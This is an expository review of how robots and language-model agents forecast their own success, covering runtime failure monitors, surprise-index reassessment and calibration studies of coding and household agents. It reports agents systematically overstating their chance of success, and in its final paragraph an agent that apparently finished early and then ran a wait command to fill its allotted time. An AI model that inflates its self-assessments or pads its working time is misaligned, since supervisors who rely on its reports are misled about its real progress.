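| Human's understanding | Congruity | Agreement between the supervisor's and the robot's expectations |

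A buyer can use a risk-averse reward to measure the value of discrimination. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 4, and a refusal scores 0, so a mission is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 80%. Over 100 missions, the program that always forecasts 85% attempts every mission and earns 25 points, while the better program declines the wet crossings and earns about 56.

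Norton and colleagues also list mission progress, reliability and the number of interventions under self-assessment. These mainly measure how well the robot performs, and a very reliable robot can still forecast its own outcomes poorly.

Several of the human metrics can be high when the forecast is wrong. Projection clarity is high if the supervisor finds it easy to draw a conclusion from the report, which may happen even when the report is incorrect. Congruity requires only that the supervisor and robot expect the same thing. Counting questions can also mislead, because a supervisor who has confidently misunderstood the report has no reason to ask any. A better test is to have the supervisor predict the results of several missions and compare those predictions with both the robot's forecasts and the actual outcomes. If the supervisor's predictions match poor forecasts, the forecasting software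 needs improvement. If the forecasts are good but the supervisor's predictions are not, the fault is probably in the report or the training.

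## Noticing during the task that the forecast no longer holds

Before setting off, the robot ran 100 rollouts of the crossing. It arrived within 30 minutes in 85 of them, and most took 24. Ten minutes into the actual crossing, it has covered ground that should have taken seven, and at this pace the whole crossing will take about 34 minutes. The supervisor could still send a second vehicle or choose a firmer route, but only if the robot's software detects that the forecast is out of date.

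Repeating all the rollouts every few seconds would take too much computation, so researchers have looked for quick checks that can run throughout the task. Some test whether the designers' assumptions still hold, and others compare the world model's predictions with what the robot observes.

### Checking the designers' assumptions

Gautam et al. proposed assumption-alignment tracking in 2022. In the fuller version, presented in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), designers start by listing the assumptions behind each of the robot's decision-making programs. In one test, a simulated blue robot had to find its way to a red charger. The assumptions for its mapping program were that the camera images were current and that nothing else in view was blue or red. The assumption for its path planner was that nothing moved except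 the robot, and for its motor controller, that the robot went straight when driving forward.

The designers then write an alignment checker for each assumption they can test, a small function that scores how well the assumption fits the latest observations, as yes or no or on a scale. They also write a few progress checkers, which measure things such as the robot's average speed so far or the share of the distance it has covered. A progress checker reflects many assumptions at once, including some that nobody listed. To reduce noise, the program smooths each alignment score, giving the new reading a weight of 70% and the previous smoothed value 30%.

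The scores correct the planner's own estimate of the total time:

$$\hat T=t+C\,\eta.$$

Here $t$ is the time elapsed, $C$ is the time the planner expects the rest of the task to take if every assumption holds, and $\eta$ is a correction factor. A factor of 1.5 means that the rest will take 50% longer than planned. To find $\eta$, the program searches its records of earlier runs for the moments with scores most similar to the current ones. For each of those moments, it looks up how long the rest of the run took compared with the plan, and it gives closer matches more weight.

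At the crossing, the robot has used 10 minutes and has 17 planned minutes left. Suppose the five closest matches are these:

| Correction factor | Weight | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 27.0 minutes |
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 28.7 minutes |
| 1.3 | 0.25 | 32.1 minutes |
| 1.4 | 0.30 | 33.8 minutes |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 37.2 minutes |

Only the top two arrive within 30 minutes, so the chance of success falls from 85% to 25%. The calculation requires records of runs in which similar things went wrong, but not a world model.

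### What the checkers caught and what they missed

Cao and colleagues tested the method on the charger task, on a simulated robot in a grid maze, and on a real arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks. In the four charger mazes, the rate of detected violations correlated strongly with the time to finish (0.78 to 0.89). A link with slow runs was to be expected, however, because the researchers caused the violations themselves by degrading the camera image or the wheels.

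The alignment checkers could tell successes from failures well near the start of the charger and block tasks, when the progress checkers had little data to use. Prediction improved more slowly in the grid maze because the robot could sense only the squares next to it, whereas the other two tasks used an overhead camera. By halfway through the allotted time, the combined checkers distinguished successes from failures well in all three tasks.

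The researchers also changed the conditions partway through a few runs. When they added camera noise after 60 seconds of the charger task, the forecast based on alignment checkers fell at once, while the forecast based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot's good start still dominated its averages. When the noise came first and then stopped, the progress forecast was equally slow to recover.

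Three other runs show how the alignment checkers can fail:

- **Damage outside the records.** The researchers damaged a wheel so badly that the simulated robot drove in circles. The checkers reported the violations, but no earlier run contained damage this severe, and the program went on predicting success for a long time.
- **A broken checker.** During the first minute of one block-arranging run, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for a stationary world did not work as designed, so the alignment forecast stayed optimistic. The progress checkers picked up the failed grasps within 30 to 40 seconds.
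- **A missing checker.** In the grid maze, extra walls appeared at step 15. The alignment forecast fell, then recovered two steps later because the robot was still approaching its goal. It started hitting walls often after step 29, but no alignment checker covered collisions, and that forecast did not respond until step 36. A progress checker that counted collisions responded much sooner.

These are single runs, so they can't show how often each problem would occur. They are still a good reason to use both kinds of checker, because the progress checkers eventually caught problems that the alignment checkers missed.

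### A second model to judge the first

The damaged wheel misled the program because the closest matches it found were not very close. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) added a second model that estimates whether the first model's prediction of success or failure is correct. It uses four inputs: the average distance to the closest matches, the probability the first model assigned to its prediction, the elapsed time as a share of the predicted total, and the share of the task already complete. The second model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

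| | Charger task: AUROC | Charger task: calibration error | Real arm: AUROC | Real arm: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First model with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second-level model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The two AUROC figures for the arm measure different things, so the large gap between them may not reflect better forecasts of success. The 0.774 is for telling successful runs from failed ones, while the 0.948 is for telling the first model's correct predictions from its mistakes. A supervisor wants to know whether the robot will succeed, and the second model's answer can be converted into that forecast. If the first model predicts success and the second gives that prediction a 30% chance of being right, the chance of success is 30%. The paper does not report how well the converted forecasts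 separate successful runs from failed ones, and it leaves combining the two models to future work.

On the arm, the first model's probability added very little to the second model, whose AUROC was 0.941 without it. Leaving out the distance to the closest matches lowered the AUROC to 0.912 but slightly improved calibration. The paper does not report a test on damage worse than anything in the records, for which distance is the obvious warning sign. The sample sizes also overstate the amount of independent evidence. The arm's 13,844 samples are individual moments, and moments from the same run resemble each other.

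### Nobody can list every assumption

Israelsen and colleagues object that a capable robot relies on a very large number of assumptions, and that designers cannot know beforehand which ones will matter or all the ways they could fail. They add that the programs needed to check these assumptions could take more computing than the decision-making software itself. A broken assumption may also change the odds of success without determining the outcome, since an agent can still succeed by luck.

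Assumption-alignment tracking handles the last point fairly well. It doesn't treat a violation as a failure, because it bases the correction factor on what happened after similar violations. In one block-arranging run, a slight change in the lighting set off several checkers. Similar changes had been harmless in the training runs, so the program still predicted success, and the arm finished in just under a minute. This depends on having suitable records, as the damaged wheel showed.

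The effort of writing the checkers is a more serious objection. The self-assessment code for the charger task ran to more than 2,700 lines, compared with about 1,100 for the software that controlled the robot. Cao, Gautam and colleagues found that designers could leave out many checkers without losing much. Every group of checkers they tried discriminated well once 10% of the task was done, and the sensor checkers alone did well from early on. They suggest that developers of common robotics software could publish its assumptions along with reusable checkers. They accept that listing every assumption may be infeasible, and rely on progress checkers to cover the gaps.

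Software can also add to the list while it runs. In *iAm.md* (2026), an AI agent writes tools for a robot, along with checks that it revises when a failure exposes an unsupported assumption. It reuses those checks for later requests. The agent completed its first task in 50 minutes when it had a document relating the task to the particular robot, but without the document it had not finished when it reached its 110-minute time limit. This is encouraging for a robot arm that can drop a block and try again, but at the crossing the supervisor might lose the robot on the first failure.

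### Measuring surprise

A robot that has a world model can avoid most of this list. Its rollouts already predict where it should be at each moment, so the software can check whether the robot is there. Conlon and colleagues do this with the surprise index, which is the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed:

$$\mathrm{SI}(e)=\int_{\pi(x)<\pi(e)}\pi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\pi$ is the predicted distribution and $e$ is the observation. The index is close to 1 for an unsurprising observation and close to 0 for a very surprising one, so a low index means high surprise. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it equals

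$$2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{|e-\mu|}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

which is the two-sided *p*-value from an ordinary significance test.

Suppose the rollouts predict that the robot will be 500 metres along its route after 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 60 metres. If the robot were at 470 metres, the index would be 0.62. It is actually at 350 metres, 2.5 standard deviations behind the prediction, so the index is about 0.01.

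A robot has more than one variable to monitor. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* defines the model quality assessment at time $t$ as the lowest index among them:

$$\mathrm{MQA}_t=\min_{i\in I}\ \mathrm{SI}(s_{t,i},\pi_{t,i}).$$

The designers choose the list $I$, so the listing problem is only partly solved. If the list contains only the robot's position, a failing battery will go undetected until the robot slows down.

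Taking the minimum means that one badly wrong prediction lowers the score, and the software can identify which variable caused it. But the experiments fitted a bell curve to each variable, which can hide an obvious problem. Suppose half the rollouts pass 10 metres to the left of a pond and half pass 10 metres to the right. The fitted curve peaks in the middle of the pond, so a robot that has driven into the water there gets an index of 1, the best possible, while one on either dry path gets 0.32. A surprise index computed from the actual two-peaked distribution would have been close to 0 in the water.

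### From surprise to a new forecast

The full algorithm, event-triggered generalized outcome assessment, works as follows:

1. Before the task, the program runs the rollouts and stores the predicted distribution of every monitored variable at each time step. It also computes a confidence value, the outcome assessment, and reports it to the supervisor.
2. During the task, it receives an observation and looks up the stored predictions for that time step.
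3. It computes the surprise index for each monitored variable and keeps the lowest.
4. If this value is above a threshold $\delta$, the program takes no further action and waits for the next observation.
5. If the value is below $\delta$, the program runs new rollouts from the present state to the end of the task. It replaces the stored predictions, computes a new confidence value, and reports it.

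In simulation, a check took 0.003 seconds on average, and a reassessment, with its ten rollouts, took 46 seconds, roughly 15,000 times as long. At that rate, the 100 rollouts from the crossing would take nearly eight minutes, more than a quarter of the time limit.

The main tests used a small wheeled robot that followed a fixed path and stopped if anything blocked it. The researchers compared model quality in three conditions, running each one 20 times in simulation and 20 times on a real robot. In the second condition, the simulated robot crossed an area that halved its speed and made its movements erratic, and the real one drove over sandbags.

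| Condition | Mean model quality, simulated | Mean model quality, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Difficult ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Obstacle missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

All the differences within each column were statistically significant. The order was the same on the real robot, but the sandbags lowered its score much less than the simulated noise did. A mean of 0.60 is far above the 0.05 threshold that the researchers used in later demonstrations, so sandbags alone might not have triggered a new forecast often.

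The researchers then tried seven thresholds in simulation, from 0, which never triggers a reassessment, to 1, which triggers one at practically every step. Higher thresholds correlated with smaller errors (−0.75) and more computing time (0.86). However, the "ground truth" for these errors was the robot's own confidence value, recalculated at every time step. The test therefore measured how closely occasional reassessment tracks constant reassessment, but not whether either predicted the task's outcome.

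### Deliveries in a changing environment

Better evidence that reassessment can improve results comes from the simulated vehicle that delivered cargo to the most promising of three goals. When its obstacles stayed still, assessing the goals once at the start worked as well as reassessing them repeatedly. In another set of tests, Conlon and colleagues moved the craters and patches of dust at the tenth time step without updating the vehicle's map. The vehicle could reassess and change goals whenever the surprise index fell below 0.05. Over 100 attempts with each method, it made significantly more deliveries than a vehicle that assessed its goals only once, and more than one that chose at random. The paper gives significance tests and a plot but not the number of deliveries, so the size of the benefit is hard to estimate.

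The vehicle monitored the number of craters and dust patches visible within ten grid squares. This was a good choice because an unexpected number of craters ahead can trigger a new forecast before the vehicle hits one. A trigger based on position alone would activate only after damage had slowed the vehicle.

Reassessment can also raise confidence. In another test, obstacles appeared at step 10 and disappeared at step 30, or the reverse, with 100 runs of each. The reported confidence fell when the route became harder and rose when it became easier. A supervisor can use a rise in confidence, for instance, to decide when to hand control back to a robot once the route is clear.

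*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes ten demonstrations that tested the exchange of control between a real robot and its supervisor, played by the paper's first author. In each run, a cardboard box appeared in the robot's path. The robot stopped, and the growing gap between its predicted and actual positions triggered a reassessment. It reported very low confidence, so the supervisor steered it around the box and gave back control. The robot then reassessed, reported high confidence and drove to the goal.

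This shows that the parts work together on real hardware. It provides almost no evidence that the reports help supervisors, because the only supervisor had designed the system and could also see the box on a video feed.

### How often the alarm goes off for nothing

If a prediction is exactly right, the surprise index for a single variable is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.05, it therefore triggers 5% of the time by chance. With three independent variables, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold is

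$$1-(1-0.05)^3\approx0.14,$$

so 14% of checks trigger a reassessment even though nothing is wrong with the model. The experiments checked once a second. If successive checks were also independent, a one-minute drive would trigger about 8.6 false alarms, and at 46 seconds each the robot would spend over six minutes on reassessments. To hold the rate to 5% per check, the designers would need a threshold of 0.017 for each variable. To hold it to 5% for the whole minute, they would need 0.0003.

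When the program estimates the mean and standard deviation from only ten rollouts, random errors in those estimates raise the false-alarm rate for one variable from 5% to about 9%. For three variables, the rate rises to about 26%.

Successive checks are not independent, because a robot that is behind schedule now will probably still be behind a second later. This correlation leaves the average rate at 14% of checks but groups the false alarms together. In the extreme case, where a robot keeps the same lead or lag throughout, 14% of drives would trigger on every check and the rest on none. The algorithm breaks up these groups because the new rollouts start from the robot's present position, which removes the lag that caused the alarm. There should therefore be well under 8.6 unnecessary reassessments a minute, though how far under depends on how quickly new deviations build up.

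Correlation between the variables also helps. If all three always deviated together, they would act as one variable and the rate would be 5%.

In the simulations that compared thresholds, false alarms were probably much rarer than any of these figures. The researchers set a minimum of 1 for the predicted variance, which means a standard deviation of at least 1 metre, because rollouts sometimes agree almost perfectly. On a flat floor, for example, every rollout predicts the same height, and without the minimum a difference of a millimetre could set off the alarm.

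Assuming a large standard deviation delays the alarm. With a standard deviation of 1 metre and a threshold of 0.05, the alarm triggers only when the robot is almost 2 metres from its predicted position, in a test area only 10 metres long. A robot that should be moving at half a metre per second would have to stand still for about four seconds to trigger it. If the true standard deviation were 20 centimetres, ordinary variation would almost never trigger the alarm, but many real problems would also go undetected.

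The results for the accurate world model also suggest that its predictions were too wide. If the predicted distribution were exactly right, the mean index for one variable would be 0.5, and the lowest of three independent indices would average 0.25. The experiments gave 0.88 and 0.91. The paper mentions the minimum variance only for the threshold tests, but a similar effect seems to have widened the predictions here. A model quality of 0.88 therefore mainly shows that the robot stayed well within a wide predicted range, not that the model has an 88% chance of being right.

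### Dangers the sensors cannot detect

Even a correct alarm may lead to a wrong forecast. The robot at the crossing is 2.5 standard deviations behind, so the algorithm runs new rollouts. But if the robot has no sensor for soft mud, its world model still describes firm ground. The new rollouts then start from the robot's current position but assume it will move as fast as it does on firm ground.

If delays are spread evenly along the route, the 24-minute rollouts now need another 17 minutes and finish after 27 minutes in total. The 28-minute rollouts finish just inside the limit. The new forecast is therefore still about 85%, although the robot will be four minutes late at its present pace. The program may trigger again a few minutes later and produce the same error. Assumption-alignment tracking does better, provided its records include muddy ground, because it multiplies the remaining time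 by a factor learned from similar runs. A world model with memory could also do better if it received data from the first ten minutes of the crossing as well as the robot's present position.

The experiments mostly avoided this problem. In the threshold tests, the simulated robot had a sensor that detected the area of difficult ground and added it to the world model. The real robot's camera identified obstacles by printed markers, and a motion-capture system in the laboratory supplied accurate positions. The researchers acknowledge that outside the laboratory a robot may detect an object without knowing what it is. A cardboard box and a concrete block can be the same size, but only the box is easy to drive over. They suggest that the supervisor could supply information the sensors miss, which seems sensible when the supervisor has that information, such as knowing that it rained the night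 before.

A misleading sensor reading can also hide a problem by matching the model's prediction. If the robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns, spinning in the mud looks the same as driving. The wheel count matches the steady progress the model predicts, so the surprise index stays high while the robot digs itself in. An independent measurement, such as satellite positioning, would reveal the difference. But if a dry crust covers a deep hole, even accurate measurements can all match their predictions until the crust breaks.

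### Monitors for learned robot policies

Many newer robots run on neural networks that learn to copy human demonstrations. These networks have no written list of assumptions and often no world model, and their designers can't collect examples of every way the networks might fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FIPER, a monitor that learns only from successful runs and looks for two warning signs.

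The first sign is an unfamiliar observation. FIPER trains a neural network to reproduce the output of another network, which has fixed random weights, on images from successful runs. Their outputs match on familiar scenes and diverge on new ones. The second sign is scatter in the policy's planned movements. FIPER has the policy generate many possible sequences of movements for the same observation. The policy has clear options if the sequences form a few tight groups, such as going left or right around an obstacle, but probably not if they are scattered. FIPER measures the scatter with entropy rather than variance, because variance would also be high for two good routes that are far apart.

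FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and predicts failure only when both totals are too high. A robot can therefore continue in a new scene without triggering an alarm if its policy still produces clear movements. The FIPER paper also reports that adding up scores from the start of a run is misleading. This can improve accuracy, but mainly because failed runs last longer and accumulate higher totals, so the alarm comes late.

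The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). The right-hand column below applies the average results to a robot that fails 15% of the time, like the one at the crossing.

| Rule for the alarm | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Average time of alarm (share of maximum run length) | Alarms that are real, if 15% of runs fail |
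|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, separate limit for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% | 31% |
| Both signs, limit set for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| Either sign, one constant limit | 93% | 57% | 20% | 22% |
| Either sign, separate limit for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% | 16% |

The researchers prefer the rule in the top row, which gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning. A supervisor might not, since more than two thirds of the rule's alarms would be false. For each monitoring method, the researchers chose the window and type of limit that scored best on these same five tasks, so all the methods would probably do somewhat worse on new tasks.

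The limit for the whole run addresses the problem of repeated checks. FIPER uses conformal prediction to set it from the scores of complete successful runs, so the bound on false alarms covers all the checks in a run together. Designers could do the same for the surprise index by recording its lowest value in each of many successful crossings, then choosing a threshold that only 5% of successful crossings would reach. This accounts for correlation between variables and over time without measuring it. However, a 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs, and the real tasks used only ten. The bound also applies only in familiar conditions, and it does not cover the per-moment limit that the researchers preferred.

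Other monitors look for different signs. Sentinel, from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, watches for erratic movements and uses a vision-language model to recognise a robot that moves steadily but achieves nothing. The paper acknowledges that failures may not all fit these two categories, and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them. *ActProbe* (2026) needs only the movements the policy produces, not access to its internal workings, and raises alarms before the failure is visible. *FailureSpot* (2026) checks the timing more strictly by comparing when the alarm went off with when the failure began. This is useful because an alarm that goes off long before anything is wrong may otherwise count as an early success when it was only a lucky guess.

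Unfamiliar tasks remain difficult. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu, 2026) presents a monitor with set limits on both missed failures and false alarms. On tasks the monitor had not seen before, those limits held in up to 86% of test runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods. This is a large improvement, but a supervisor still could not treat the limits as guaranteed. The monitor also predicts the type of failure, which helps the supervisor decide whether to steer the robot around an obstacle or stop it.

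The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar to the rollouts used for robots with a world model. It estimates the present risk from the camera image, then predicts how the proposed movements would change that risk, so it can warn before the robot makes those movements. Like the other monitors, it estimates the risk of failure, not the time of arrival. At the crossing, it could replace the surprise index as the trigger for new rollouts, but the supervisor would still need those rollouts to know whether the supplies will arrive within 30 minutes.

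## How well language-model agents predict their own success

When a person or program prompts a language-model agent for its probability of success, the model writes a number the same way it writes any other text. It usually runs no simulations, whereas the ground robot got its 85% by counting rollouts. The prompt can come before the task, during it, or after the agent has submitted its work.

The supervisor therefore can't break the 85% down into late arrivals and lost robots, or into chance and missing knowledge. Real rollouts are possible for some of this work. For example, an agent that repairs software could attempt a repair 100 times on copies of the code and count the successes. But that would take about 100 times as much work as doing the job once. It also requires a test for whether a repair succeeded, and a supervisor with such a test could instead keep the first attempt that passed.

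### Short coding problems, before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems. They warned the models that a failure after a confident prediction would be very costly. The models attempted the problems in a separate session. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a problem before giving its prediction.

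Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better at predicting their own success. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability increased and AUROC seemed to rise, but most still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

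The second experiment put a price on failure. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python problem, and could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The results of accepted contracts stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them. Half the contracts were solvable. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

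$$\frac{a-b}{2}\text{ dollars},$$

which is 50 cents for perfect foresight and zero for a model that accepts everything.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Profit can rise without a better AUROC because it also depends on the cut-off, which is how confident a model must be before it accepts a contract. For example, a model that accepts 97% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones makes 3.5 cents per contract. If it ranks the contracts the same way but raises its cut-off, so that it accepts 70% of solvable contracts and 35% of unsolvable ones, it makes 17.5 cents. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

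After eight contracts, all the models still predicted success more than half the time on average, even though the prompt told them that earlier failures were a sign of overconfidence. Their decisions were sensible given those predictions, since each model accepted contracts above a fairly consistent probability and declined those below it. Most of the errors came from the probabilities being too high. The consistency of these thresholds is some evidence that the models' stated probabilities are connected to their decisions.

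The contracts were probably easier to judge than ordinary work, because the researchers drew them from 271 problems that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. A model could tell these apart with only a general sense of which problems are hard. Problems that one model can solve and another can't would test self-knowledge better, but the researchers didn't include them.

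### Asking again after every step

Barkan and colleagues also gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its fix.

The final estimate had a significantly higher AUROC than the first for only four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off), although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each fault. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, so their AUROC improved. Then confidence on the failing tasks caught up, and the AUROC dropped below its starting value.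 Several Sonnet models recovered when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished repair.

Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident as it worked. Models that reasoned at length before each answer predicted their success no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

### Why seeing the solution can make the estimate worse

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, more directly compared estimates made before and after the work. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent built on the same model made the estimates. Before the repair, this agent could read the project but not run or change anything. Afterwards, it could also read the patch (the first agent's changes). In a third version, they told it to look for bugs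 in the patch before giving an estimate.

The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Estimate with the patch in view | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Same, after looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

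All three models were slightly worse at distinguishing successes from failures when they could see the patch. An ideal forecaster would do no worse, since it could ignore the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. When shown the patch, it judged that the logic seemed sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

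This explanation is plausible, particularly when the same model wrote and reviewed the patch, because it may miss the same mistake both times. The effect itself is less certain, because with 100 tasks the 95% interval for each AUROC is about 25 points wide and none of the differences is significant. If the patch made no difference, all three models would still do worse with it about one time in eight. The reviewing agents also couldn't run the code, so the result may not apply to an agent that tests its own repair.

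Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate of 27%. The drop was slightly larger on successful repairs (46 points) than on failed ones (38), so a supervisor who stopped runs after a sharp drop would have stopped some that were going to succeed. The Claude Sonnet models tested by Barkan and colleagues grew more confident instead, perhaps because they judged their own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent look for signs of confusion in another agent's work. A change in confidence is hard to interpret if it depends this much on which agent is asked and how.

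These figures describe models from late 2025 and earlier, and the gap between predicted and actual success is likely to change as models improve. If a newer model solved 73% of the same tasks and still gave an average estimate of 73%, its average overconfidence would disappear even if it were no better at telling good repairs from bad ones. AUROC measures that ability, so it is more useful for comparing successive models.

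### Confidence that only follows the clock

Estimates made during a task raise a further problem, because they can score above chance just by falling over time. In the crossing example, the robot could report a confidence value every minute until it arrives or the supervisor gives it up for lost after 60 minutes. Each report would be labeled by whether that run arrives within the 30-minute limit. Over the 100 rollouts, a timer that replaces the robot's software, starting high and lowering the value a little every minute, has an AUROC of 0.71.

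The timer does this well because failing runs last longer. Every report after the 28th minute comes from a run that will miss the limit, and the timer gives those reports its lowest values. During the first 24 minutes, when a warning would be most useful, it gives the same value on successful and failing runs.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) controls for this effect. Its main agent, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on simulated household tasks in a text environment called ALFWorld. At each step, the agent chose an action and rated its chance of completing the task from 0 to 100. It succeeded in about 20% of runs, but those runs contained only 5.7% of its steps. If every failed run used all 30 permitted steps, the successful runs must have averaged about seven steps.

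Confidence can also look informative because some tasks are easier than others. An agent may be confident on easy tasks and doubtful on hard ones without being able to tell whether its current attempt is going well. Hathidara therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and also at the same step of that task. The baseline predictor used only the step number and gave lower scores to later steps.

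| AUROC for eventual success | Untrained agent | Step number alone, same runs | After training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all steps | 0.740 | 0.817 | 0.799 |
| Within one task, all steps | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.673 |
| Within one task, at the same step | 0.633 | 0.5 | 0.659 |
| All tasks, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.499 | 0.761 |

Before training, the step number predicted failure within one task about ten points better than the agent's stated confidence did. The agent's confidence still showed some foresight, with an AUROC of 0.633 at the same step of the same task, where the step number cannot help.

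### What training on outcomes changed

Hathidara trained the agent by having it attempt each task six times and rewarding every confidence value $c$ with $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is one minus the Brier score of a single forecast, so the expected value of this reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of success. The agent also earned a reward for completing the task. The training method, group-relative policy optimization, makes outputs more likely if they earn more than the average for the same task.

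The version of training in the table added a small bonus of $0.1\times4c(1-c)$ to keep the agent from always answering 0 or 100. This bonus moves the best answer from $p$ to

$$c=\frac{p+0.2}{1.4},$$

so the agent earns most by giving a hopeless attempt 14%. That probably explains most of its remaining overconfidence. After training, its confidence averaged 16%, when about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs.

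Over all steps, the calibration error fell from 0.419 to 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to 0.052. Most of this improvement came from learning that success was rare, since a constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054. The first three steps give better evidence of a gain beyond this, where the Brier score fell from 0.229 to 0.137 and a constant forecast would have scored about 0.16.

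Training did not help the agent tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Mean within-task AUROC rose from 0.651 to 0.673, but the two averages cover different sets of tasks, because the measure can only be computed for tasks with both successes and failures. On the 12 tasks that qualified both before and after training, AUROC changed by −0.013, indistinguishable from zero. The trained agent's 0.673 is also below the 0.750 obtained by using the step number as the predictor on the untrained agent's runs. Across all tasks and steps, the step number was still the better predictor after training, with an AUROC of 0.844 against the agent's 0.799. Hathidara had chosen in advance within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test, and none of the four versions of training passed it.

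After training, the agent was quicker to recognise which tasks it would fail. At the first step, AUROC across tasks rose from 0.562 to 0.642. In a separate check before training, the agent had answered exactly 50% at that step on all 64 tasks. The improvement made little practical difference to a supervisor deciding what to assign. If the supervisor had assigned only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, about 36% of attempts would have succeeded before training and 35% after.

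On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, within-task AUROC improved by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. Hathidara could not tell whether the calibration reward caused this, because training also made the agent state a confidence value more reliably. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model improved slightly on the household tasks, from 0.697 to 0.729, but the difference could be due to chance.

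### How long the work will take

More recently, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to software projects and automated research. In separate runs, each agent did the tasks with no time limit.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
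|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Average ratio of forecast to actual time | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

These agents overestimated how long their own work would take, whereas people usually underestimate it. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports larger overestimates, of four to seven times, often because a model predicted minutes for a task that took seconds.

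Much of Sol's error is consistent overestimation, so dividing its forecasts by three would help. The same correction would do little for Astra or Fable, whose errors are mostly scatter. Given Fable's typical error, a task forecast to take 30 minutes could take 12 minutes or 78. The forecasts do distinguish long tasks from short ones. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol's and Fable's forecasts were on average about eight times as long, and Astra's were 13 times as long. Some of the scatter may come from the test, because an agent can take different amounts of time on the same task and its speed depends partly on the company's servers.

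Astra was much better at working for a set time than at predicting how long it would need. When told how long to work, it stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and it typically missed by a factor of only 1.2. A supervisor who needs an answer at a particular time may therefore do better to set the duration than to ask for a forecast. However, the agent may spend part of that time idle. In 14 of the 158 runs whose records the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait.

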